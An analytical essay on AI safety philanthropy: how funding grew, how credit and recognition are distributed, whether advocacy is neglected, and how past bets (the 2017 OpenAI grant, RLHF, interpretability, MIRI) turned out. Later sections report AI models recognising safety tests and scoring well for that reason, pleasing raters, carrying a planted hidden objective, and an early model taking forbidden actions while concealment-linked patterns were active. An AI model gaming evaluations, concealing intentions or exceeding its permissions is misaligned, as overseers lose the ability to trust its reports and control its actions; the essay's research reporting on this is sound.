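Public alarm can't explain all of the growth in funding, because some of it came first. Coefficient Giving doubled its AI commitments in 2025. Its talks with Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Resolution announced the grant in July, so the talks began by 19 June at the latest, before the Hugging Face break-in. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field. AI's growing prominence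 hadn't yet brought in much money from new funders.

A larger overall budget explains a good part of the increase. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, with about 35% going to its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work. In 2026 it gave GiveWell $1 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, and by September it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. Together with the $1 billion for AI, that is at least $2.15 billion. AI would have received about $750 million of this if it had kept its 35% share, so roughly $400 million of its $650 million increase matches the growth of the whole budget, and only $250 million reflects AI's larger share. The calculation could still understate the effect of arguments about AI, since Moskovitz and Tuna may have decided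 to give everything away faster partly because they expect transformative AI soon.

The donors' tastes matter too. Tuna told Stanford PACS that most people had advised the couple to give according to their passions, but that they chose to pay for research on causes instead. That research is one reason a Facebook fortune went to AI safety, though the 2024 withdrawal shows that the couple's own limits can still override it. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, publishes a list of priorities that includes off-switches and speed limits for AI, so applicants can see what he favours before they write their proposals.

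Legal limits can also make a funder's grants differ from its priorities. American tax law heavily penalises private foundations for funding lobbying, so a foundation that thought lobbying more valuable than research might still spend most of its money on research. An outsider who looked only at its grants would think it valued research more.

Records of rejected applications would help to separate these explanations. If funders turn down strong advocacy proposals, their priorities or legal limits are responsible, and the reasons staff recorded should show which. If funders receive almost no such proposals, the cause is a shortage of applicants. Comparing a donor's grants to AI and to other causes before and after a jump in the donor's wealth would show how much of the growth came from having more to give. Researchers could test the effect of framing directly by having grantmakers score two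 versions of the same proposal, one describing it as preventing catastrophe and the other as improving the reliability of AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has some of the data needed. It expected to give $2–4 million through its 2026 Freedom Track, one of three groups of recommenders, but recommended $31 million. If it published the recommenders' curves and the weights that Tallinn and Moskovitz gave them, outsiders could work out whether the track's recommenders had found unusually good projects or the donors had trusted them more.

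## Who gets credit, and what is overlooked?

A grantmaker who handles $23 million a year can't check every project from scratch, so she relies partly on what other people think of the applicant. Those opinions are informative, but they favour people whose work is easy to see.

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, such as when both make the same discovery or sign the same paper. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. O'Brien and colleagues cite Merton when they warn that funders and newcomers may follow the most visible labs and crowd out less publicised work that would do more good. Their own survey has a similar weakness, because they mostly invited people who had written well-known papers and would have missed researchers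 whose good work had gone unnoticed.

Small advantages in credit can compound. Suppose two teams do equally good work, but one starts with twice the credit, and each year funders divide their money in proportion to the previous year's credit. The better-known team will keep getting twice as much money. If readers also give it 10% more credit than the other team for work of the same quality, after ten years it will get about five times as much (2 × 1.1¹⁰).

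A good reputation is still evidence, and ignoring it would waste money. But funders make a mistake if they count it more than once. This happens when one funder backs a team because of its reputation and a second treats that grant as independent evidence of the team's quality.

Funders also like results they can count. A lawyer commenting on a Transformer article complained that people shape their theories of change to suit funders who want a certain number of converts to full-time safety work or changed practices at companies. Suppose one programme places 30 people in safety jobs, 27 of whom would have found such jobs anyway, and another persuades five good managers not to quit. The first can report 30 placements though it added only three people, while the second kept five but has little to report because nobody changed jobs.

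Work that prevents harm is even harder to notice. If an engineer had closed the gap that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, few people outside the company would have heard of her. Someone who persuades a colleague not to publish a dangerous method can't claim credit without drawing attention to the method.

These errors last longer when a few people do most of the judging. If three funders each overlook 30% of good projects and judge independently, all three will overlook a given good project only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they rely on the same two referees, the figure could stay near 30%. But having more funders also creates more chances to approve something harmful. If each approves 5% of harmful projects, at least one of three independent funders will approve a given harmful project about 14% of the time.

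### How the community judges itself

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the community that worries about existential risk from AI sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: online community-building (through forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

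On the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, the lead author said the team began its research in 2022 by looking at grants from FTX's Future Fund. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Newcomers tended to read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Researchers posted work on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. The community also had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations.

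Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers on the forums. The community that introduced her to these ideas also decides which papers are worth her time. This helps people who already know the forums, because they can get comments within days, while someone with an equally good idea who has never heard of LessWrong may get none.

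Some insiders share the concern. When FAR AI asked interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* about the community's mistakes, their answers included insularity, a lack of independent thought and neglect of policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

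Ahmed and colleagues started with people who had FTX grants. These people had already impressed a funder committed to effective altruism, so they may not be typical of safety researchers, and the field has grown a lot since 2022. The team also chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so the study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, many of which also have favourite books and powerful referees. Ahmed isn't a neutral observer either. On the podcast she called ChatGPT's public release "a marketing stunt" and said that institutions had fallen for the hype about AI. According to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, she and her colleagues were also studying how alignment researchers work, which could show more directly how those researchers decide whose results to trust.

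### Two groups that rarely write together

Much safety research has little to do with existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two academic databases in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers that might be relevant. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, then read through the collection and kept 383.

These papers were sorted into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which can, for example, make a system misclassify images because some of its training labels were wrong. Other common subjects included monitoring AI systems and badly specified goals. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

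Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with existential risk puts off researchers who don't share that concern, and makes people who doubt the danger resist safety measures in general. How safety is defined also affects who gets credit. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about the field in ways that conflict with it. Under this definition, a university researcher who corrects a hospital's biased software is a safety researcher, but the 2025 headcount of 1,100 probably wouldn't include her.

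The 383 papers can't show what share of all safety research concerns existential risk, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums and most preprints, where much of that work appears. The papers also don't show that the other work deserves more money. Critch expected companies to pay for robustness research anyway, so finding many papers on the subject doesn't rebut his argument.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. By keyword, 44.6% of the selected papers were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics and 9.5% mixed.

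They then looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, compared with about 50% if safety and ethics specialists had paired up at random.

The 83.1% needs qualifying because Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics specialists' were with other ethics specialists. Combining these two figures gives exactly 83.1% if the calculation excludes every collaboration involving a mixed author. The 83.1% therefore seems to describe collaboration among specialists, who make up only about half the authors. However, an author needs only a few keywords from the other side to count as mixed, so the label doesn't prove that someone belongs to both communities.

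Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific authors, which many fields have. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

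So the divide is real, but less extreme than 83.1% suggests. It affects recognition because people often hear about good work through their collaborators. A safety researcher who needs a method for auditing a model might not know that an ethics researcher has already published one. But co-authorship doesn't show who reads or cites whom, so the two groups may learn from each other more than they write together.

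### Is advocacy overlooked?

According to Rethink Priorities' summary, Dickens's 2025 review covers 34 areas of interest and identifies 77 organisations. It concludes that policy advocacy and communication are neglected, and that they receive less than 10% as much funding as research, based on "quick estimates". Dickens looked closely at only two areas and says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much money goes to each kind of work, so the 10% figure is a weak basis for a funding decision.

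His evidence about particular jobs is better. He found seven organisations that talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI, some of which had at most one full-time person doing it. He named only three that wrote AI safety bills, one of them mostly defunct. Someone who had drafted such bills told him that few people did this work and that they wished more would. Many politicians who would support a bill won't write one, so a finished draft can make a real difference.

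Dickens also argues that people already know enough to propose some useful laws, and that research helps less if time is short. He thinks laws can be passed because the public favours regulation, and a California safety bill passed the legislature in 2024 and failed only when the governor vetoed it.

Communication also seems neglected. Dickens mentions that a project to test messages about AI risk was moving slowly for lack of money. Many of the people Todd spoke to in 2024 called communications the biggest problem facing AI safety. A reader who had worked on surveys replied that leading organisations would spend many hours of valuable staff time on a survey, then balk at paying about $10,000 to run it. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticised a technical community for sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into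 political action.

There are several objections to paying for more advocacy. Laws that slow AI down could delay medical advances, or delay help with other existential risks. They could hold back careful companies while reckless ones carry on. The laws might never pass, and the advocacy might backfire.

Dickens replies that a delay of a few decades matters little compared with extinction, and that most people in the field think AI is 10 to 100 times as dangerous as all other existential risks combined. The first reply is persuasive if future generations count for about as much as people alive today, but less so to someone who cares mainly about living people, many of whom would die during such a delay. He prefers international agreements because they would avoid giving reckless companies an advantage, but he thinks there is little political will for a strong treaty.

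The evidence that additional advocates would succeed is mixed. Dickens cites a 2009 book on lobbying that found most factors didn't predict who would win. One of the best predictors was the number of former government policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. That supports hiring people with government experience, but it doesn't show that a new graduate who joins an advocacy group will achieve much. Dickens could be right that the field has too few advocates even if the next applicant isn't well suited to the work.

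### Managers, mentors and people outside the hubs

Todd heard in 2024 that the field still lacked people "who can practically get stuff done", as well as mentors and managers. Yet he noticed former leaders and managers going back to research and other direct work. One reader guessed that they had taken on management reluctantly, when few others could do it. They may also have missed getting credit for their own results, since a manager's name seldom appears on the papers her team publishes. Todd's notes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

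Support work helps many projects a little, so its benefits are easy to miss. Dickens illustrates this with LessWrong. Suppose there are ten kinds of safety work worth 1 point each, and the website makes all of them 20% better. The website is then worth 2 points, compared with 5 for a well-chosen policy project, so he favours the policy project. But if one of the ten kinds is the policy work worth 5, the website improves that too, and its value rises to 2.8 (20% of 14). The policy project is still worth more, but the website is better value for money if the policy project costs twice as much.

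Experienced people can find it hard to offer this kind of help. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as operations, law and communications. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Thirteen people can't show how common the problem is, and some of them may have been unsuited to the jobs they wanted. Still, AI safety is short of managers, so people in the field should want to know why experienced professionals struggle to get in.

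There is even less evidence about people who work far from the main hubs, such as the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Evaluators who rely on personal references will hear more about people their friends have met. Samuel Buteau's success with Canadian MPs shows that one person can achieve something outside the hubs, but one case is little evidence of how many others go unnoticed. Nobody seems to have compared how equally good applicants inside and outside the hubs fare with funders.

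### Undervalued or unpromising?

A kind of work may get little money because people underrate it or because they have judged it correctly. Dickens's argument for making AI safer for animals shows how easy it is to confuse the two. He supposes that even an AI that serves human values has a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. Work on this problem gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so he infers that it is more cost-effective. This follows only if the money would achieve about as much in both areas.

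It helps to look for reasons why people would neglect the work even if it were valuable, and to set them beside reasons to doubt its value. Dickens's review suggests both for several kinds of work:

| Work | Why people might neglect it even if it were valuable | Why it might do little good |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting AI laws | Many drafts are never published, so their writers get little credit | Legislators may not use the drafts |
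| Peaceful protests | Large funders fear that their money would make a protest look fake | Talking directly to policymakers may achieve more per dollar |
| AI advocacy in China by foreigners | Western funders may know little about Chinese politics | Officials may distrust it, and a blacklisting is almost impossible to undo |
| Welfare of digital minds | Other AI risks get more attention | Nobody may work out which minds are conscious before transformative AI arrives |

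Of these, drafting laws seems most likely to be undervalued, because there is a specific reason drafters get little credit and someone close to the work wants more of them. Foreign advocacy in China seems least likely to be undervalued. Protests may suit small donors better than large ones, since many small gifts wouldn't make a protest look fake.

People who tried the work and stopped can also help show whether it was undervalued. If they left because they ran out of money while legislators were still asking for drafts, it probably was. If they had enough money but nobody used what they produced, more funding is unlikely to help. To test the need for support work, a funder could offer an organisation a choice between an extra $150,000 and an experienced operations manager who costs the same. An organisation that chooses the manager probably needs one, even if outsiders never notice her work.

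A small trial can also help if someone decides in advance what would count as success. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an area is undervalued, and that a trial would succeed 60% of the time if the area is undervalued and 20% of the time if it isn't. One success raises that 30% chance to 56%, and a second independent success raises it to 79%. If the first trial fails instead, the chance falls to 18%, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that the area is hopeless.

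### Can funders correct the credit?

Prizes can reward unknown people, especially if the judges don't see their names. They suit work that someone can submit as a document, such as a proof or a draft law, much better than they suit ten years of good management. The judges' assumptions also affect what people enter. Dickens mentions a contest for safety plans that would work on short timelines. It allowed plans that use AI to solve alignment, so entrants had no particular reason to write the plans he wanted, which would still work if that approach failed. Prizes can also spread the organisers' ideas, and Ahmed and colleagues study prize competitions as part of the community's culture.

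Paying for past results lets funders judge what someone achieved instead of what they promised. But if a project costs $50,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success, the reward has to be at least $250,000 for the person who takes the risk to break even on average. People without savings still need money at the start. Rewards also do nothing to discourage harmful gambles. If another project has the same chance of success but also a one-in-five chance of doing serious damage, its organiser can expect the same reward, because she won't be charged for the damage. Funders could refuse to reward any project that was reckless when it began, even if it turned out well.

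Open calls reach people whom grantmakers have never met, but well-known applicants keep their advantage unless reviewers judge at least part of each application without seeing the applicant's name. Open calls also create a lot of reading for a field with few grantmakers. Since applicants tend to propose whatever a call seems to favour, a funder who wants to find overlooked work could list no preferred subjects in part of the call.

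Public evaluations let outsiders check a funder's reasoning and save other funders from repeating the work. Evaluations of support organisations would be especially useful if the evaluators interviewed the researchers who depend on those organisations. But everyone could adopt the first published opinion, which would recreate the problem of relying on a few trusted evaluators. Publishing several independent reviews at the same time would reduce that risk. Evaluators may also soften their criticism in public, so some funders will still want a private opinion.

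Funders could also test their own judgement. A funder could make 50 grants of $40,000 as usual, and another 50 of the same size to applicants chosen at random from those it would normally reject, excluding any project that might do harm. The random grants would cost $2 million. Three years later, reviewers who don't know which group each project came from could judge the results. If 40% of the usual choices and 20% of the random ones turned out well, the funder would have fairly good evidence that its staff can recognise promising work. If the groups did about equally well, it would have reason to look harder at the applications it turns down, although 50 projects in each group are too few to reveal a small difference.

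## How have earlier judgements of importance turned out?

A funder that tested its judgement with random grants would wait years for results. Some older decisions already provide evidence, although nobody set them up as experiments.

### OpenAI's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

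In the announcement, the funder also predicted that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be "extraordinarily important", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That October, the funder recommended an eighth as much for one of those groups as it had for OpenAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The funder was right about OpenAI's importance. In 2026, KTVU's *Live updates* on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company put its value at $852 billion.

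Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter, but that doesn't show that its board seat there reduced risk. Its list of questions for later reviews included whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. That is a good test, but outsiders can't apply it without knowing what happened in private meetings. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 a board that included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days and Toner left. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour rather than of neglecting safety, so the episode is weak evidence about what the seat achieved for safety. It does show that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to prevent their return.

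Karnofsky argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*) that OpenAI had set some important precedents. He thought it was probably more interested in the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He agreed that faster progress is bad if it leaves less time to prepare, but said this wasn't the only consideration.

Some criticism of the grant came before its results were known. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right about the endorsement, the grant's greatest effect may have been on careers, because newcomers who trusted Open Philanthropy had a reason to think working at OpenAI was good for safety. Open Philanthropy's choice relied heavily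 on its technical advisers' views about which companies mattered. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, which let readers allow for it but didn't provide an independent opinion.

A broader charge is that people worried about AI risk helped to create the companies now racing to build AI. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a speaker in a LessWrong discussion who claims that these people and their ideas played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The speaker would prefer a world without any of the three, though with a lot of uncertainty. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the quotation, was impressed by the same influence and didn't share the regret, so the two could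 agree on the history and still disagree about whether the movement had done well.

Worried donors certainly put money into these companies. Salon (2024) criticises Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, for helping to start the race he fears. Dustin Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Forbes India reports that his and Cari Tuna's stake, since moved into a non-profit vehicle, was later worth an estimated $500 million. This doesn't show that the companies would have failed without such donors. OpenAI also had $38 million from Musk in its early years, and it might have looked for investors sooner.

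Anyone who blames the movement for Anthropic should also count the founders' donations. According to a comment on *The AI people have been right a lot*, all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could come to about $37.8 billion. But nobody listed this as a reason for the 2017 grant, so it would be luck rather than evidence of good foresight.

### Did human feedback make AI safer or easier to sell?

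Christiano spent much of his time at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers that the second model scores highly.

His 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends that choice. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He expected simple versions of the method to fail with more powerful systems, partly because people can't always tell whether an action was good. Building the method let researchers look for such failures in real models. It also provided parts for more ambitious schemes, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

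Critics say RLHF mainly turned an awkward text generator into a product. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. Christiano thought the free, convenient chat window mattered more, and that training on well-written example conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

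Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it on examples without RLHF. If so, its behaviour suggests that examples weren't enough for a usable product. *What just happened?*, a 2026 critique by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, adds that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger. But the small model had also learned from written examples, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either. Still, Demis Hassabis, whose company Google DeepMind had a rival product to build, has said that a real chatbot needed RLHF. Christiano probably underestimated its commercial value.

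Habryka and Christiano also estimated the size of the harm. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total investment at $200–500 billion, making this a 2–5% increase, a figure Christiano was prepared to accept. Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka thought this extra investment would speed up AGI perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment.

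If each lost week of preparation adds 100 microdooms (an invented figure), Christiano's estimate comes to 100–400 microdooms, about as many as 6 to 25 new researchers would avert over their careers if each averted 16. By that reckoning, RLHF's benefits could have outweighed this harm if it made later safety work even slightly more effective.

The two men also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would mostly help sales. *What just happened?* applies Habryka's point more widely, since safety-minded researchers led this kind of work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Suppose each of three such teams could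 build a method this year, and without any of them it would arrive a year later. Each team can truthfully say that the others would have built it anyway, but together they bring it forward by a year.

Any argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway applies to its benefits as well as its harms. A defender can't use that argument to dismiss the commercial effect, then claim full credit for what RLHF taught safety researchers. Christiano takes the more careful position that doing something sooner or differently can matter even when someone else would eventually have done it.

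The research also gave people a reason to build stronger models. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by henryaj, quotes a passage saying that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer for GPT-3, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. According to *What just happened?*, he justified this scaling partly as a help to alignment, since a weak model can't hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Its author also complains that the better oversight methods that RLHF was meant to lead to mostly never came, and that Anthropic increasingly replaced human judges with AI ones. This criticism is too harsh if AI judges turn out to be reliable, but people still have to find out whether they are.

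### Do safety scores just track capability?

If the same research makes a model both safer and more useful, we may learn little about safety work from a better score on a safety test. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities examined this problem in a study of "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

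They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. Using principal component analysis, they combined these into one capability score, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about three quarters. They then calculated how closely each safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. For n models with no ties, this rank correlation is

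ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, had a correlation of around 0.8 with model capability. More capable models were clearly less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Some other tests, including certain measures of bias, were much less strongly correlated with capability.

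A test whose scores have a 0.8 correlation with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods. But if scores rise whenever companies build better models, a donor who pays for higher scores may be funding improvements that would have happened anyway. It is more useful to compare models of equal capability, with and without the safety method. A test with a low correlation isn't necessarily important, since it may measure something trivial.

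These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier. Apollo Research found that a later model, Claude 4.6, often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A capable model could therefore score well on safety because it recognises the test, so safety scores could rise with capability even if behaviour outside tests did not improve.

### From full understanding to useful tools

Interpretability once seemed to offer a way round this problem, because researchers could look inside a model instead of trusting its answers. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, did more than anyone to start the branch called mechanistic interpretability. In the early 2020s, its most ambitious supporters hoped to translate a network's internal calculations into steps that people could follow. Someone could then check whether a model was planning to deceive its makers, even if it behaved perfectly.

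Much of the work came to depend on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns that researchers try to label. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with them. A much simpler detector trained on the model's internal activity was better at spotting harmful requests. That December the team, led by Neel Nanda, said it would stop treating complete understanding of models as the main goal. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first and measure whether they helped. Other researchers, including Leo Gao at OpenAI, still defended the goal of complete understanding.

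The change is strong evidence against sparse autoencoders, because the team had invested heavily in them and had good reason to want them to work. It is weaker evidence against interpretability as a whole. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A sceptical reader of *The AI people have been right a lot* compared this to killing cancer cells in a dish, because the researchers had planted the problem themselves. Access to the training data may have helped the three teams as much as interpretability did.

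Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a less artificial case. When early versions of the model took some forbidden actions, internal patterns linked to concealment were active, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear. Interpretability researchers had hoped for this kind of evidence. But Anthropic was examining its own model, and people had chosen the labels for the patterns. Investigators also already knew which episodes looked suspicious, and finding a deception that nobody suspects would be a much harder test.

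So the early hopes were too high, but the subject was worth studying. The 2025 expert survey is consistent with this, since respondents ranked checking and applying interpretability methods well above mapping features and circuits.

### MIRI gives up on its own plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed direction more drastically. Its researchers had worked on mathematical questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares described the approach in 2015 as looking for what people still couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. MIRI warned outsiders not to expect this work to lead directly to a safe product.

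In December 2020 MIRI said the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would now prioritise policy and communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders wanted governments to agree to halt the development of more powerful systems. The book by Soares and Yudkowsky followed in September 2025, and Soares's crowded meeting in Congress came a year later.

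Did the failure show that the theory was a bad bet? Suppose someone in 2017 gave a 50% chance that the approach was promising, in which case it would succeed one time in five, and otherwise gave it a one-in-a-hundred chance. When it fails, the probability that it was promising drops only to about 45%:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

Most long shots fail even when they are worth trying, so a single failure can't show that the attempt was a mistake. MIRI's researchers also had reasons for pessimism beyond the result itself. They had learned things that a calculation with only two outcomes, success and failure, leaves out, including why certain approaches failed.

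Some people outside MIRI still think the mathematics is worthwhile. *What just happened?* expresses hope that it could help align neural networks that companies build without understanding. It says MIRI and Christiano both neglected this use because they saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch.

MIRI's newer work is easier to judge in the short term, since anyone can count readers, meetings and bills. But it's too early to call the change a success, because MIRI wants an international halt, and interest from six members of Congress is far short of that. The years of theory may also have given MIRI's spokesmen some of their current credibility, in which case the two strategies aren't fully separate.

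### What counts as success before any catastrophe?

Human survival so far is very weak evidence about which of these judgements were right, because no AI system has yet been capable of ending humanity. Adoption by developers, accurate predictions and problems found early are better evidence, but each can mislead.

| Judgement | Adoption by developers | Predictions | Problems found early |
|---|---|---|---|
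| OpenAI grant | OpenAI accepted the board member | Right about OpenAI's importance | Mostly confidential |
| Human feedback | Widespread | Right that it was practical | Models learn to please their raters |
| Interpretability | Partial, in safety checks | Full understanding hasn't arrived | A planted objective and signs of concealment |
| MIRI's theory | Little | Progress has been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected | Described dangers before anyone could test for them |

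Adoption shows that a method works outside a laboratory, but companies also adopt methods that help sell their products. Adoption is better evidence of a safety benefit when the method has drawbacks for the company, such as a delayed release or a less helpful product. RLHF's adoption is weaker evidence because RLHF made models more attractive to customers.

Dylan Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and criticised its focus on AI in a Vox article. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he was wrong and now trusts this community far more. He notes that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate forecasts at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, though they greatly underestimated how much companies would earn. Forecasts like these are harder to fake because they are written down in advance.

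That record is a good reason to take the community's next forecasts seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the community's projects work, since people can foresee a problem correctly and still fail to solve it. Matthews's memory of the conference may also be selective. He names Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who all became influential, but readers can't tell how many others there made similar bets and achieved nothing.

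Finding problems early comes closest to the purpose of safety work. A fair test of a new tool would compare people who have it with people who don't. Suppose auditors receive 20 models, ten of them with planted faults. If they find eight faults with an interpretability tool and five without it, the tool should be credited only with the three extra faults, and any false alarms should count against it. Anthropic's experiment had only one hidden objective and four teams, too few to measure such a difference reliably.

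Judging the safety movement's effect on a whole field also means subtracting the work that would have happened anyway, since companies would have done some interpretability research without the movement. Developing a method sooner helps if the method detects deception, but it can do harm if the method mainly attracts investment.

Hindsight also distorts judgements of failure. Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to do and having nine "fail embarrassingly" in the hope that one would succeed spectacularly. If ten bets each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that all of them fail (0.9¹⁰), so even a sensible funder may have nothing to show. But a funder could use the same reasoning to excuse any failure, unless they had stated the odds in advance.

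Open Philanthropy did better than most by publishing its questions before it knew the answers. It also planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three-year grant. The questions would have been a stronger test if Open Philanthropy had attached a probability to each and had someone outside both organisations do the final review.
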